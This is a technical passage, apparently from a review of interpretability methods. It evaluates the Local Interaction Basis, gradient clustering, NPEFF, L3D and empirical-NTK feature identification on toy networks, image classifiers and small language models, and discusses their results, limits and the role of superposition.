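Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the Local Interaction Basis on five small transformers trained on addition modulo 113. The Fourier circuits in such networks are well understood, so the researchers knew what a good decomposition should show. They compared the basis with plain PCA, which does not depend on how later layers use the activations.

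The Local Interaction Basis was better than PCA at ignoring activity that the network doesn't use. The comparison covered the first 25 features between the attention layer and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer made of ordinary neurons. Across the five models, 14 PCA features received information but passed none on, compared with 3 features in the Local Interaction Basis.

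The Local Interaction Basis features themselves were no cleaner than PCA's. Among the ten most important features of each layer across the five models, 74 Local Interaction Basis features had more than 90% of their variance at a single frequency, compared with 68 PCA features. The difference comes entirely from one model, where the counts were 13 for the Local Interaction Basis and 5 for PCA. In the other four models combined, PCA was slightly ahead, with 63 to the Local Interaction Basis's 61.

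The benchmark for interactions was the number needed to keep accuracy above 99.9%. The Local Interaction Basis needed fewer than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. In one model, it needed 133 interactions across attention and 82 across the MLP. A version based on the final outputs, closer to the original Interaction Basis, needed 131 and 82, so the choice of gradients seems to matter little.

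In one model, the clusters mostly matched separate Fourier frequencies, the main ones being 49, 38 and 36. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this model as the simplest of the five. They also lowered the clustering algorithm's resolution setting, which affects cluster size, from its default of 1 to 0.5. They found less clear clusters in the other models and conclude that the clustering did not work reliably. The example shows that Fourier circuits can appear as clusters in such a graph, but someone who didn't already know the frequencies would have had no obvious way to tell which model and setting to trust.

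### Small photographs

The second test used five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each network had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified about 47% of the test images correctly, only a little better than the 41% achieved by a linear classifier on the raw pixels.

Here the Local Interaction Basis needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer of every network. Keeping 25 interactions between each pair of layers was enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. Between the two hidden layers, that is less than 1% of the roughly 3,600 possible interactions.

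In each layer, a single feature carried most of the distinction between animals and vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random image from one group scores higher than a random image from the other. The final layer's feature reached 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's full output. PCA spread the same information over several directions.

The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the feature's variance. To test whether the remaining variance was noise or a second function, the researchers set the feature to its average value for the correct category. The network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

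The network's output identifies the category on 88.2% of images, and it names the right class on about 54% of those. If it did equally well on the remaining images once their category was corrected, its overall accuracy would rise to 54%. The measured accuracy after the intervention is close to this, so the intervention seems to have fixed the category without damaging the finer distinctions. This is good evidence that the feature is a separable part of the computation, and it is the clearest such result in these tests.

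### Language models

Bushnaq and colleagues then tested two language models: TinyStories-1M, which has about a million weights and writes simple stories, and GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with 85 million weights by their count. They measured how many interactions they could remove before the loss rose by 0.1. They call this threshold arbitrary and the rise relatively large. A rise of 0.1 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 10%.

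On GPT-2 small, 80% to 95% of the interactions could be removed in either the PCA basis or the Local Interaction Basis. The Local Interaction Basis was somewhat sparser in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. On TinyStories-1M, it was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer.

The researchers computed the gradients for the smaller model, TinyStories-1M, on 50,000 text sequences, but for GPT-2 small they used only 500, which already took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU. They can't tell whether the size of the model or the size of the sample explains the better result on TinyStories-1M. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because removing 90% of the interactions instead of 80% still wouldn't have been enough for their purposes. Two layers with 768 features each have about 590,000 possible interactions, so removing 90% would leave about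 59,000.

The first four features of GPT-2 small were easy to interpret. They tracked a token's position in the text, and position explained about 97% of their variance. One marked the first token, one rose steadily along the text, and two rose and fell in a wave. PCA found very similar features.

Few of the other features made sense. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, though also to many other tokens. Another had most of its strongest activations on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain why it was moderately active elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues could make little sense of the interactions apart from the influence of position, and they found no evidence of modules in either language model.

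### Does superposition explain the failure?

The Local Interaction Basis can't find more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The researchers ruled out superposition at the start because they wanted to test the simplest version of the theory and to try something different from the rest of the field, according to Apollo Research's summary of its own work, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). After seeing the results on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues speculated that this assumption was wrong.

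Superposition could defeat the method. In the earlier example of three features at angles of 120° in a plane, suppose that only one feature is active at a time. The next layer has three ReLU neurons, and each computes the dot product of the activations with one feature's direction. When the first feature is active with strength 1, the neurons receive 1, −½ and −½, so they output 1, 0 and 0. The network separates the features perfectly. But if the features are equally common and equally strong, both G and M are multiples of the identity matrix, so the method cannot single out a basis. Even if we choose the first axis to match one feature, the other two features have components along both axes. The graph then has five interactions, although three would be enough to describe the computation.

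Bushnaq and colleagues also judged the features from sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than their own. Sparse autoencoders can find more features than a layer has dimensions, so this fits the explanation. But these autoencoders also favor features that are rarely active, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two properties.

The Local Interaction Basis would handle rare features poorly even if there were enough dimensions for all of them. An interaction of strength 1 that occurs on one token in 10,000 has a root mean square of only 0.01, so the ablation test would remove it early, and the average loss would barely increase.

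The modular-addition results are a stronger reason for doubt. A handful of frequencies should fit easily into a 128-dimensional activation space, yet the clusters were unreliable and the features were no cleaner than those from PCA. Superposition probably didn't cause those failures, so the method has other weaknesses, which may also have affected the language-model results. The small gradient sample for GPT-2 small and the assumption that layers don't interact are also possible causes.

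The experiments don't establish that superposition was responsible, because they didn't vary the amount of superposition while keeping everything else fixed. One could do this by training small networks on known features and changing only the number of features relative to layer width. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to extend the Local Interaction Basis to allow more features than dimensions. Some of them later took a different approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Like *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), it looks for directions in weight space that matter on only some inputs.

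## Factoring the curvature of each example

The Local Interaction Basis averages its gradients over the whole dataset, which hides rare interactions and mixes separate modules, as the summed Hessian does. One remedy is to keep a separate curvature matrix for every example and look for a small set of directions that accounts for all of these matrices.

### What separate matrices reveal

Take the two tasks from earlier whose steep directions, a = (1, 0) and b = (½, √3/2), are 60° apart. Suppose that every example uses both tasks, but in different amounts:

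```
F₁ = 2aaᵀ + bbᵀ = | 2.25  0.43 |    F₂ = aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ = | 1.5   0.87 |
                  | 0.43  0.75 |                      | 0.87  1.5  |
```

Neither matrix has a or b as an eigenvector, and the eigenvectors of the sum F₁ + F₂ affect both tasks equally. But the two matrices together are enough to find a and b, even though no example uses one task alone. The determinant of αaaᵀ + βbbᵀ is ¾αβ, which is zero only if α or β is zero. So the only rank-1 linear combinations of F₁ and F₂ are multiples of aaᵀ and bbᵀ. For example, 2F₁ − F₂ = 3aaᵀ and 2F₂ − F₁ = 3bbᵀ.

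The factorization requires the proportions of the tasks to vary between examples. If every example used the tasks in the same ratio, all the matrices would be multiples of one another, and keeping them separate would not help.

### Gradient clustering

A simpler way to keep examples separate is to sort them into groups. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a language model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, and they look for these skills by clustering the model's predictions:

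1. For each prediction, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1 and compute the cosine between each pair.
3. Convert the cosines to similarities between 0 and 1, and apply spectral clustering, a standard way to group items that have high similarity to one another.

They applied this to 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights outside its embeddings. They used only tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%, because a model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it. When they used 400 clusters, many but not all were coherent. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for the same reason. One contained various numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence.

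Clustering puts each prediction in exactly one group, which makes sense only if each prediction depends on one skill. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, as one would expect if several skills contributed to each prediction.

### How NPEFF works

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, allow each example to use several components in different amounts. The name stands for non-negative per-example Fisher factorization. Matena and Raffel published an extended version in 2026 that applies the method to language models with up to 1.7 billion weights. It has six steps:

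1. For an input x, compute the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) for every possible answer y and multiply it by √p(y | x, θ). Stack the results as the rows of a matrix G. The example's Fisher matrix is then F = GᵀG. With C possible answers and N weights, G has only CN entries, while F has N².
2. If there are too many answers, replace the rows of G with a smaller number of random combinations of them, each of which takes one backward pass. On average, the combinations preserve GᵀG. A singular value decomposition can then reduce the number of rows further.
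3. Use a random projection to shorten each row from N entries to a few thousand. Each new entry is a sum of randomly chosen old entries with random signs, and each old entry contributes to about 32 of these sums.
4. Scale each example's Fisher matrix so that the squares of its entries sum to 1. Otherwise, the components mostly describe a few outliers with very large matrices.
5. Find vectors h₁, …, h_m and coefficients Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 that minimize

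   Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ‖²,

   where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each hⱼ is a component, and Wᵢⱼ measures how much of it example i uses.
6. Convert the components from the shortened space back into directions in weight space.

Together with the Fisher approximation to the KL divergence, step 5 gives a prediction about weight changes. A small change δ alters the predictions on example i by about

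½αᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(hⱼ·δ)²,

where αᵢ is the size of the Fisher matrix before scaling. Because the coefficients are never negative, the contributions of different components add up and can't cancel.

The algorithm for step 5 alternates between updating the coefficients and updating the components. To update Wᵢⱼ, it multiplies the current value by example i's actual curvature along hⱼ, hⱼᵀFᵢhⱼ, and divides by the curvature that the current factorization gives, Σₖ Wᵢₖ(hₖ·hⱼ)². In the two-task example, suppose h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and both coefficients for F₁ start at 1. The actual curvatures are 2.25 and 1.5, and the factorization gives 1.25 for both. The coefficients become 1.8 and 1.2, and further rounds bring them to the correct values of 2 and 1.

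The components are updated by ordinary gradient descent. Each update to a coefficient multiplies its current value, so a coefficient that reaches zero stays at zero. For this reason, Matena and Raffel first train the components alone for 1,000 steps, then train the components and coefficients together for 3,000. They have no proof that the algorithm converges, but in practice the error never rose.

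These updates use the gradients only through dot products, which the random projection roughly preserves. With 8,192 entries per projected vector, as in some of Matena and Raffel's tests, the typical error in the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is about 0.01. The 2023 version instead kept only the largest 65,536 of about 330 million entries in G, which lost much more information. Its most common score was around 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no information about the Fisher matrix and 1 means a perfect copy.

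Step 6 has to recover hundreds of millions of numbers from a few thousand. Matena and Raffel use compressed sensing, which assumes that most of the unknown numbers are zero. If b is a shortened component and R is the projection matrix, they look for the direction z that minimizes

|z|₁ + ‖Rz − b‖² / 2μ.

Here |z|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of z's entries, which favors directions with few non-zero weights, and μ sets how closely the projected direction has to match the component. This step usually takes a few seconds. Rotating the axes of weight space doesn't change the factorization, but it can change whether a direction is sparse, so this last step brings back the assumption that individual weights are meaningful units.

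### Tasks with few possible answers

If there are only two possible answers, the gradients of their log-probabilities are proportional to each other. Let g be the gradient for an answer with probability p. The two terms of the Fisher matrix then add up to

F = p/(1 − p) · ggᵀ,

so each example has curvature in only one direction. G-NPEFF, a cheaper version of the method, factors the matrix ggᵀ from a single gradient per example. On a two-answer task, it uses the same matrices as the full method after scaling, and in a test on GPT-2 Medium the two versions gave identical results. With more answers, G-NPEFF discards part of the curvature. On a task with ten answers, it reduced the time needed to compute one example's data from 3.5 seconds to 0.4 on an A6000 GPU.

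The formula also implies that NPEFF is limited in two-answer tasks, where an exact factorization assigns each example to a single direction, just as clustering does. This is because a non-negative sum of matrices hhᵀ can equal ggᵀ only if every h in the sum is a multiple of g. If some h had a part perpendicular to g, the sum would have curvature in that perpendicular direction, which ggᵀ lacks.

In the dog-breed classifier, an image with both snout and ears has the gradient g = (1, 1). The two detectors have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose outer products can reproduce the diagonal of ggᵀ but not the off-diagonal entries. A third component along (1, 1) would fit perfectly, so with enough components the method would tend to find a "snout and ears" module that the network doesn't have. The problem didn't arise in the earlier example with F₁ and F₂ because its two tasks had separate losses.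 L3D, which splits the gradients themselves, could also avoid it, since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### Components in small language models

Matena and Raffel tested the extended version on SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million weights. The model performed four tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative (SST2), choosing one of ten topics for a question from Yahoo Answers, choosing one of 151 labels for a request to a digital assistant (CLINC150), and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA). They used 512 components for CLINC150 and more than 2,000 for the Yahoo questions. For one set of tests on TriviaQA, they used 40,000 questions and 256 components.

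The examples with the highest coefficients for a component usually shared an obvious theme. For one film review component, the theme was remarks about running time, such as "runs 163 minutes". For two trivia components, the themes were questions about which motorway connects two places and questions about the number of sides or edges of a shape.

To check these impressions, Matena and Raffel showed human raters and the language model Gemini 3 groups of five examples from the Yahoo and trivia tasks. For each task, 50 groups were the top examples of a component and 50 were random. Raters said whether each group had a common theme, and "maybe" counted as a yes. Matena and Raffel then repeated the Gemini rating with components from GPT-2 Medium on the Yahoo questions. Gemini found a theme in 92% of the components and in none of the random groups.

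They also counted how many components were tuned to a single prediction, meaning that the model gave the same answer to all the top examples. A second count covered components whose top examples shared the correct label but not the model's prediction. The idea is that a method that separates several influences on an answer should find components of both kinds, and others that match neither. These are the percentages for SmolLM2-1.7B, a larger model from the same family:

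| Method | Reviews: same prediction | Yahoo: same prediction | Reviews: same label only | Yahoo: same label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| G-NPEFF | 64.8 | 89.8 | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| NPEFF | 65.2 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 1.4 |
| Singular value decomposition of activations | 24.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Singular value decomposition of gradients | 10.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
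| Sparse autoencoder | 6.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Matena and Raffel found a similar pattern in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. In SmolLM2-360M, across five random starts, 69% to 72% of NPEFF's components for film reviews were tuned to one prediction, and about 15% shared only the label. For CLINC150, the figures were about 24% and 20%.

Gradient clustering clearly did little more than sort examples by the model's answer. G-NPEFF had nearly the same problem on the Yahoo questions, so the curvature from the other nine answers makes a large difference there. The case against sparse autoencoders is much weaker, because their features may represent properties of the text unrelated to the task's labels, which this test doesn't count. The "same label only" count is also fragile, because one wrong prediction among otherwise uniform examples can move a component into that column.

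### Disrupting one component

The formula for the KL divergence suggests that disrupting a component, by moving the weights along hⱼ, should change the predictions most on the examples with high coefficients for it. To test this in the 2023 version, Matena and Raffel first removed the parts of hⱼ that lay along other components, except those whose cosine with hⱼ was above 0.35, because removing a very similar direction would leave little of hⱼ. They then moved the weights a distance of 0.1 in each direction along what was left of hⱼ. For each direction, they divided the average change on the component's top 128 examples by the average change on 10,000 random ones, and they reported the higher ratio.

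For a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the median ratio was 7.64. For SmolLM2-360M, the average ratio was between 13 and 17 on film reviews and between 9 and 22 on CLINC150, depending on the random start. The top examples in the SmolLM2 tests did not have larger Fisher matrices than random examples, so the model wasn't simply more sensitive on them to every change. On GPT-2 Medium, the average ratios were:

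| Method | Film reviews | Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| G-NPEFF | 37.0 | 30.6 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.77 | 9.66 |
| Singular value decomposition of gradients | 14.7 | 5.40 |

Even with ratios this high, much of the disruption can fall on other examples. If 128 examples out of 10,000 change by 15 times the average, they account for only 19% of the total change. Some of the rest may be legitimate, since other examples can use the component less strongly.

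High ratios are also partly built into the method. An example has a high coefficient for hⱼ because its predictions are sensitive to changes along hⱼ, so moving the weights that way should affect it more than most examples. The test does confirm that the quadratic approximation holds for a step of this size and that compressed sensing recovers a usable direction. In the 2023 version, Matena and Raffel also took the top examples from data they had not used to find the components, which rules out overfitting. But the ratios could be high even if the top examples did not share a mechanism.

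Matena and Raffel also ran a less circular test by trying to repair the BERT model. They fitted 64 extra components to examples that the model got wrong. From the old and new components, they then selected 48 for which the model got at least half of the top 16 examples wrong, and treated these as faulty heuristics. Moving the weights along a component's direction hⱼ raised the model's accuracy by at least half a percentage point for only four of the 48. The components may not have been real heuristics, or a step along hⱼ may damage a heuristic without making the model use a better one.

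### Do shared sensitive weights mean a shared mechanism?

Two examples can have similar gradients only because their texts are similar. For a single token, the gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output. The cosine between two such gradients is therefore the cosine between the inputs times the cosine between the output gradients. If both are 0.9, the cosine between the weight gradients is 0.81, even in an untrained network.

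Many of NPEFF's components could be explained this way. The top examples of one CLINC150 component were five versions of "can you put a stop on my bank account", and one Yahoo component grouped copies of the question "What is black hole?". A comparison with an untrained network, or with groups chosen for similar wording, would show how much the components depend on the trained weights.

The same formula suggests why one mechanism can produce very different gradients. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so both its inputs and the gradient at its output depend on the token being copied. Two examples that use the same head to copy different words may have almost perpendicular gradients. In early experiments, Michaud and colleagues found that their method had trouble grouping such predictions, and they removed many of them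 from the data. Induction is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, so this failure is strong evidence against using gradient similarity to decide which predictions share a mechanism.

Evidence from networks with known structure is more favorable. Michaud and colleagues trained a small network on 500 subtasks, each selected by its own control bit. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Examples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average than examples from different subtasks. Shared input can't explain much of this, because one extra matching bit raises the expected cosine between two inputs only from about 0.49 to 0.51. The similarity probably comes from the neurons the network uses for each subtask. But the clusters were imperfect. Their sizes fell off more slowly with rank than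 the known subtask frequencies, with an exponent of about −1.1 instead of −1.4.

Matena and Raffel tested the 2023 version on a transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program that determines whether one simple statement implies another. For 30 of the 32 components, the top examples all shared at least one concept used by the program. When they used 128 components, this was true of 92. The components therefore often correspond to concepts the program uses, but those concepts are also properties of the input, so similarities in the text could reveal them without the weights.

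The most detailed evidence comes from editing the examples. One component for film reviews seemed to represent praise for a person's work on a film, and 106 of its top 128 examples named someone. These examples had an average coefficient of 0.192, which fell to 0.094 when Gemini removed the names and to 0.014 when it made the reviews negative. But Matena and Raffel also wrote reviews that praised an actor or director by name and had a coefficient of exactly zero. The first part of one such review had a coefficient of 0.120 when shown alone.

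A Yahoo component behaved similarly. It responded to questions such as "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" but had a coefficient of zero on "What is your favorite song?", where other components responded instead. It also responded more strongly to "least favorite" than to "preferred", so the word "favorite" seemed to matter more than its meaning. This makes some sense because only the topic matters in this task.

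The model may still use a component's weights on an example where that component's coefficient is zero. Suppose that an example's Fisher matrix is bbᵀ and the components are unit vectors a and b, 60° apart. The best factorization gives a coefficient of 1 to b and 0 to a, but the example still has a curvature of ¼ along a. When components overlap, each one's coefficient depends on how much of the example's curvature the others explain.

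That outcome also depends on the settings. With more components, broad ones tended to split into narrower ones, and the method provides no way to determine the right number. Matena and Raffel also ran the factorization from different random starts and paired the components that matched best. For film reviews, the average similarity between the paired components' coefficients was 0.83 with 32 components and 0.61 with 512. For CLINC150, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.81. Matena and Raffel suggest that film reviews involve fewer major factors, so the additional components pick up minor and noisier ones. If so, a component that doesn't reappear from another random start is a poor candidate for a module, even if its top examples share a clear theme.

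## Decomposing gradients into subnetworks

NPEFF can't split a curvature matrix that comes from a single gradient. Brianna Chrisman, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey avoid this problem in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* by splitting the gradients instead. Their method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), learns a set of directions in weight space, which they call subnetworks, with the aim of reconstructing any example's gradient from only a few of them.

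### Gradients between pairs of examples

The gradient of the training loss would be a poor starting point, because it is zero on any example that the network fits perfectly. The behavioral loss is no better, since its gradient is always zero at the trained weights. Chrisman and colleagues therefore compare the network's output on an example x with its output y_r on another, randomly chosen example, and compute

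g = ∇D(f(x, W), y_r).

W stands for the weights, and D is the squared distance between the outputs or, for models that output probabilities, the KL divergence. The reference y_r stays fixed, so g shows which weight changes would move the output on x away from y_r or toward it. A uniform output or the average output could also serve as the reference, and both gave reasonable results in early trials. Chrisman and colleagues preferred the output on a random example because the network always produces such an output itself.

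These gradients are closely related to curvature. If D is half the squared distance, then g = Jᵀ(f(x) − y_r), where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Averaging ggᵀ over many references gives

JᵀCJ,

where C is the average outer product of f(x) − y_r with itself. This has the same form as the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, JᵀSJ, but it gives more weight to output changes that lead toward the network's other outputs.

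Like the summed Hessian of two tasks, this average contains less information than its separate parts. If half the gradients lie along a = (1, 0) and half along b = (½, √3/2), the earlier pair of directions 60° apart, then neither a nor b is an eigenvector of the averaged matrix, although both would be obvious in a plot of the gradients.

Even so, separating the snout and ear detectors would help L3D only if some dog pictures activated one without the other. If every picture showed both features, a single subnetwork covering both detectors would reconstruct all the gradients with half as many parts.

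### The algorithm

L3D learns two matrices. The encoder turns a gradient into one coefficient per subnetwork, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into a gradient. Each column of the decoder is a subnetwork. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of examples, pair each with a random reference from the same batch, and compute the gradients g at the trained weights.
2. Multiply each gradient by the encoder.
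3. Keep the 10% of coefficients with the largest absolute values across the whole batch and set the rest to zero. With 32 examples and 10 subnetworks, this keeps 32 of the 320 coefficients, so one example can use several subnetworks and another none.
4. Multiply the remaining coefficients by the decoder to get a reconstruction ĝ.
5. Compute the error ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖ and adjust both matrices to reduce it.
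6. Rescale every column of the decoder to length 1.

The network's own weights stay fixed during this process. To save memory, L3D restricts each subnetwork to a low-rank change in every weight matrix. A rank-1 change to a 100 × 100 matrix is an outer product of two vectors, so it takes 200 numbers to store instead of 10,000. Rotating the neuron axes doesn't affect the rank, so this restriction doesn't favor individual neurons. Rescaling the weights affects L3D's result, because both the error and the length of a subnetwork depend on ordinary distance in weight space.

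Chrisman and colleagues test a subnetwork v by computing f(x, W + δv), where δ sets the size and sign of the step. The sign of v is arbitrary because L3D is equally likely to find v or −v.

When subnetworks overlap, moving along one of them should affect examples that don't use it, even if the decomposition is perfect. Suppose L3D has found a and b. An encoder that reproduces both exactly needs the rows (1, −1/√3) and (0, 2/√3). An example with gradient b doesn't use subnetwork a, since its first coefficient is ½ − ½ = 0, but a step along a still changes its divergence at a rate of a·b = ½. A step along the encoder's first row would not change this example's divergence to first order. That row points in the same direction as the earlier projection that damaged task A but not task B. The encoder's rows might therefore give more selective interventions than the decoder's columns, which Chrisman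 and colleagues used.

### Four toy models

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks whose subnetworks they could predict in advance:

| Task | Network | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the inputs | 5 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | 5 of rank 1 | 19% |
| Compute fixed linear combinations | 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons | 10 of rank 1 | 6.4% |
| The same, with inputs active in groups | 30 inputs in 6 groups | 8 of rank 3 | no figure given |
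| Square each input | 5 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 5 of rank 2 | 32% |

(For the second network they write "5 hidden layers", but they probably mean neurons, since it has the same architecture as the first.)

In the first network, two hidden neurons have to store five inputs, of which only a few are active at a time. L3D found one subnetwork per input, containing the weights that store that input and read it out. Moving the weights along a subnetwork mostly changed the output for its own input, and slightly changed the outputs for inputs stored in overlapping directions. A long enough step switched the computation off completely. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference between inputs that are active together. But this is an easy test, because each weight serves only one input.

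The second network is harder to decompose because its circuits are in superposition, meaning that they share weights or, more generally, have overlapping directions in weight space. It computes y = Ax, where A is a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3, so the weights leading to one output carry contributions from all ten inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork for each input. Chrisman and colleagues recovered the entries of A up to a scale factor, with an r² of 0.92, by multiplying the weights along the strongest path through each subnetwork. This is better evidence than a low reconstruction error, because L3D had no access to A.

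In the third network, the inputs come in groups of five that are always active together. L3D used six of its eight subnetworks, one for each group, and left two unused. Without spare subnetworks, training often got stuck at a poor solution. Each group should need a change of rank 5, but rank-1 subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well, so the reconstruction error is a poor guide to the size of a circuit. In a linear task, each input makes its own contribution to the output, and these contributions were separable in the previous network. L3D merged them here because no example activated one input without the rest of its group.

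Chrisman and colleagues used the fourth network to test L3D on outputs that depend on the weights in a more complicated way. L3D again found a subnetwork for each input, and moving the weights along it changed the matching output a lot and the others only slightly. Longer steps began to affect other outputs, but they report, without giving numbers, that the ratio of intended to unintended changes stayed very high. When they moved the weights along two subnetworks at once, the two matching outputs changed mostly independently.

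The L3D paper attributes much of the 32% error to the rule that keeps only 10% of the coefficients. With five subnetworks, this allows an average of half a subnetwork per example. Using 10 or 15 subnetworks reduced the error, and each active one still represented a single input. With only three, L3D represented three of the inputs but not the other two.

### How many circuits can share a network?

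Chrisman and colleagues report interventions only for the first and fourth networks, so they did not test selectivity on the network they built to study shared weights. The fourth network may share weights too, but its ten neurons per layer are enough for each of the five inputs to have two of its own.

Theoretical work on circuit superposition gives some reason to expect L3D to handle shared weights. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes a way to pack many small networks into a large one. It concludes that the large network can't hold more circuits than it has weights, although it can represent more features than a layer has neurons. The large network's weight vector is the sum of the small networks' weight vectors. If these vectors are linearly independent, an encoder can separate them exactly, as in the example with a and b. No linear encoder can do the same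 for activations that represent more features than they have dimensions.

Some of the original calculations were wrong, because the errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects the construction and estimates the maximum number of circuits as roughly

D² / (z²d²),

where D is the width of the large network, d is the width of each circuit and z is the number of circuits active at once. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 2, this gives 2,500 circuits, compared with 100 if every circuit had its own neurons. (The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.)

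The largest errors in this construction come from active circuits leaking into inactive ones, which then pass the disturbance back as noise in the next layer. These errors first appear in the second layer. The first three toy models have only one hidden layer, so L3D's success on them is little evidence that it can find circuits that share weights across several layers. A better test would use a deep network with far more circuits than could each have their own neurons.

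### A language model and an image classifier

Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to parts of two real models, with little tuning. The first was one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories. They trained 100 subnetworks on 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. The reconstruction error was 40%, so the squared length of the error was about 16% of the squared length of the gradients.

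Most of the subnetworks seemed to have a recognizable theme. For one, the five most affected predictions all came after "Thank", and for another, after "Once upon". A third affected predictions of nouns after phrases such as "They went to the" and "Tim threw the", where the likely next words are "hospital" and "ball". The researchers call their main examples "cherry-picked", though they list the other active subnetworks in an appendix. They did not ask independent raters to judge the themes.

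As with some of NPEFF's components, the clearest themes are also the ones that similar wording could explain without a shared mechanism.

The second model was MobileNet-v3-small, an image classifier. L3D split one of its convolutional blocks into 100 subnetworks, using 10,000 small photographs. The reconstruction error was 23%, lower than for the language model, but 40% of the subnetworks were never active. Some of the others responded to animal faces, colors, backgrounds or objects, but many were harder to interpret than those in the language model. Chrisman and colleagues report no interventions on either model, which leaves open whether moving the weights along one of these subnetworks would change only the relevant predictions.

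### The same derivatives, arranged by example

A related approach multiplies the same derivatives J in the opposite order, giving JJᵀ instead of JᵀJ. While JᵀJ has a row and a column for every weight, JJᵀ has a row and a column for every example (or for every combination of example and output, if there are several outputs). Each entry of JJᵀ is the dot product of two examples' gradients, and the matrix is called the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK). *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) looks for features in its eigenvectors, since each eigenvector assigns a number to every example.

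The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If v is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with a non-zero eigenvalue, then Jv is an eigenvector of JJᵀ, and it lists how much each example's output changes per unit step along v. For the earlier model θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x² with data at x = −1 and x = 1, the kernel is

```
JJᵀ = | 3  1 |
      | 1  3 |
```

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), which is the constant feature, and (1, −1), which is the feature x. Their eigenvalues, 4 and 2, are twice the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues found earlier, because the Hessian averages over the two data points.

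Lin first tested this on a network with one hidden layer that had learned addition modulo 29. The kernel's spectrum had two groups of 56 eigenvalues, each followed by a sharp drop. With 14 distinct frequencies, two variables have 56 sine and cosine waves in total, which matches the size of each group. The first group of eigenvectors spanned almost exactly the waves in the inputs a and b, and the second spanned those in a + b and a − b. The overlap for the waves in a + b was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random vectors.

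The first group existed before training. It comes from how the inputs are encoded, because the first layer contributes to the kernel only when two examples share a number. The second group is evidence of learning, because its overlap with the sum waves was small at the start and rose fastest around the time the network began to generalize to new sums.

Lin then studied a one-layer transformer that used only two frequencies, and computed a separate kernel for each set of weights. In the final layer, the top five eigenvectors contained nearly all of the four waves in a + b, with an overlap of 3.97 out of 4. In the other layers, the top five matched the waves in the inputs almost as well. Four more training runs showed the same pattern less clearly. In those runs, the second group of eigenvectors at the MLP's output captured only 38% to 68% of the waves in a + b, though not all of the networks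 had fully learned the task.

These overlaps compare whole subspaces, so they don't show that the eigenvectors separate one frequency from another. As with two tasks of equal curvature, the eigenvectors can mix frequencies that have similar eigenvalues. Lin's method found the space that contains the Fourier circuits, but separating the circuits would take another step, such as L3D's search for sparse directions.

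The largest test used Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million weights, on 1,024 passages from children's stories. Lin labeled each passage with the grammatical properties of the next word and computed 25 eigenvectors for each of the 18 layers. For each property, she chose the best eigenvector on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The eigenvectors did better than the same number of PCA directions on 13 of 14 properties. For nouns, their AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.964 for PCA. In three repeats with new passages, the eigenvectors did better in 36 of 41 comparisons.

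The labels probably favored the kernel over PCA, because they describe the word the model is about to output, and only the kernel depends on the derivatives of the model's output. A test on properties that the model uses internally but doesn't output directly would be fairer.

### From a small step to a large one

Lin describes these results as correlational because she didn't test them by changing the weights. Such a test could move the weights along Jᵀu, the direction in weight space that matches an eigenvector u of the kernel. It would also check the assumption, which her method shares with L3D and NPEFF, that derivatives at the trained weights predict the effect of a large change.

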